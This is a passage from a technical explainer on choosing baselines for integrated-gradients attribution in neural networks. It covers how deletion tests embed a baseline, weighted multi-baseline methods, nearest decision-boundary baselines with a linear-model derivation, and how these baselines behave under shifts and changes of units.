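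*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) also reports that a black baseline works poorly for dark objects. An average over a large and varied collection such as ImageNet can hide this weakness, but an average over a specialised collection may not. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for photographs of skin cancer because black is strongly associated with melanoma, so the baseline would reduce the attribution given to the lesion itself. Averaging over more patients would not remove these errors, because they all lower the lesion's attribution.

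### Quality scores that contain a baseline

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels and records how far the output falls. But the test has to put something in their place, and that replacement is itself a baseline. In the two-pixel network, the image with a black left pixel and a white right pixel has an output of 2. Replacing one pixel at a time gives:

| Replacement colour | Fall in output, left pixel | Fall in output, right pixel |
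|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 |
| White | 2 | 0 |

These are exactly the scores from integrated gradients with a black baseline and with a white baseline. In a deletion test, the map whose baseline matches the fill color, black or white, would therefore do better, so the result would not show which baseline is better in general.

Larger studies have the same problem. Among other measures, Myana and colleagues use the accuracy information curve, which starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. On EVA-02, the blurred baseline ranks second-best on this measure but second-worst on two others that add or delete pixels. We would expect this if the blurred start favoured the blurred baseline, but it isn't proof, because a baseline made by rearranging parts of the image shows the same pattern, and the pattern does not appear on ResNet101.

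Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, use a deletion test to choose between baselines automatically. They start with six baselines for each photograph:

- a black image and a white image
- the photograph's median colour
- the average colour of its four corners
- two images of random noise

In one approach, researchers compute an attribution map for each baseline and count how many of the top-ranked pixels they have to mask before the model's output falls by half. The fewer pixels this takes, the more weight the baseline gets in the final average.

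The weighted version improved the deletion score by 27 per cent on average across seven image classifiers, compared with an equal average of the same six maps. Part of this gain is expected, because the method selects baselines with one deletion test and is evaluated with another. The 12 per cent improvement in overlap with object outlines is more independent evidence, although a classifier may also rely on the background. With weighting, the method took about 5.7 times as long.

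The "neutral" value given to masked pixels is a seventh baseline that is easy to overlook. If someone shifts the data and converts the six listed baselines but not this value, the deletion counts can change. This can change the weights and the final map, even though the map for each separate baseline stays the same.

### Guidance on choosing a baseline

The most specific recent advice comes from Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*. Their review of earlier comparisons found no general solution. One study had better results with average colours than with zeros, while another tried several common baselines and found none that was best. They propose that a baseline for a classifier should meet three conditions:

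1. It lies on the decision boundary, where the classifier has no preference between the classes.
2. It lies within the range of the data, where training has shaped the classifier's behaviour.
3. It is the closest such point to the input.

The third condition is meant to keep the path from crossing the boundary several times, which would mix gradients from different parts of it.

Morasso and colleagues find points on the boundary between two classes by starting from a data point and repeatedly stepping towards a random example of the class that is currently less likely. They take longer steps when the predicted probability is further from 0.5, and stop once it is close enough to 0.5. They then choose the boundary point nearest to the input.

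A constant shift moves the data, the decision boundary and the nearest boundary point by the same amount. A baseline at the nearest boundary point therefore moves with the data, and integrated gradients gives the same map before and after the shift. A search for this point follows the same steps on the shifted data if it uses the same random choices.

Morasso and colleagues tested the search on four artificial data sets. Two had two features, one had three, and the last consisted of 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 features, of which 53 carried information about the class. The search found the same boundary as an exact method on the two-feature data sets, and a projection of the data supported its results on the other two. In their examples, integrated gradients gave only positive scores when the baseline was the nearest boundary point, but both positive and negative scores with more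 distant baselines.

They treat the positive scores as a sign of reliability, but the geometry alone can produce them. In a linear classifier with score $z = w \cdot x + b$ and a boundary at $z = 0$, the nearest boundary point lies in the direction of the weights:

$$x_0 = x - \frac{z}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w, \qquad w_i (x_i - x_{0,i}) = z\, \frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

Every feature's share of the score is proportional to its squared weight, so all the attributions have the same sign. The shares are also the same for every input, so two patients with equal scores would get identical explanations even if different symptoms produced them. Because the signs of the attributions no longer show whether a higher value of a feature favours the class, Morasso and colleagues recommend looking at the distances and the average gradients separately.

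The nearest point also depends on the units. If both features have a weight of 1, each gets half the credit. Converting the first feature from centimetres to millimetres multiplies its values by 10 and divides its weight by 10, which reduces its share of the credit from 50 to about 1 per cent. The baseline therefore passes the shift test but violates affine scale invariance. Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only integrated gradients and only artificial data, so it is unknown how well their baseline works on real medical data.

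Another option is to attribute the output to a hidden layer. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) applies integrated gradients to a network's feature maps instead of its pixels, and finds that baselines of zeros and of average feature maps give similar scores for the concepts it studies. A compensated input shift leaves the feature maps unchanged, so it cannot affect these scores with either baseline. However, the scores only describe what matters at that layer and do not identify which pixel values matter.

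Regression has no decision boundary, so the user has to decide which comparison is of interest, as in the climate study. Mamalakis and colleagues recommend always stating the baseline. The safest way to describe it is by what it represents, such as "the average map for 1850–1880", which means the same thing in every encoding, unlike "all zeros".
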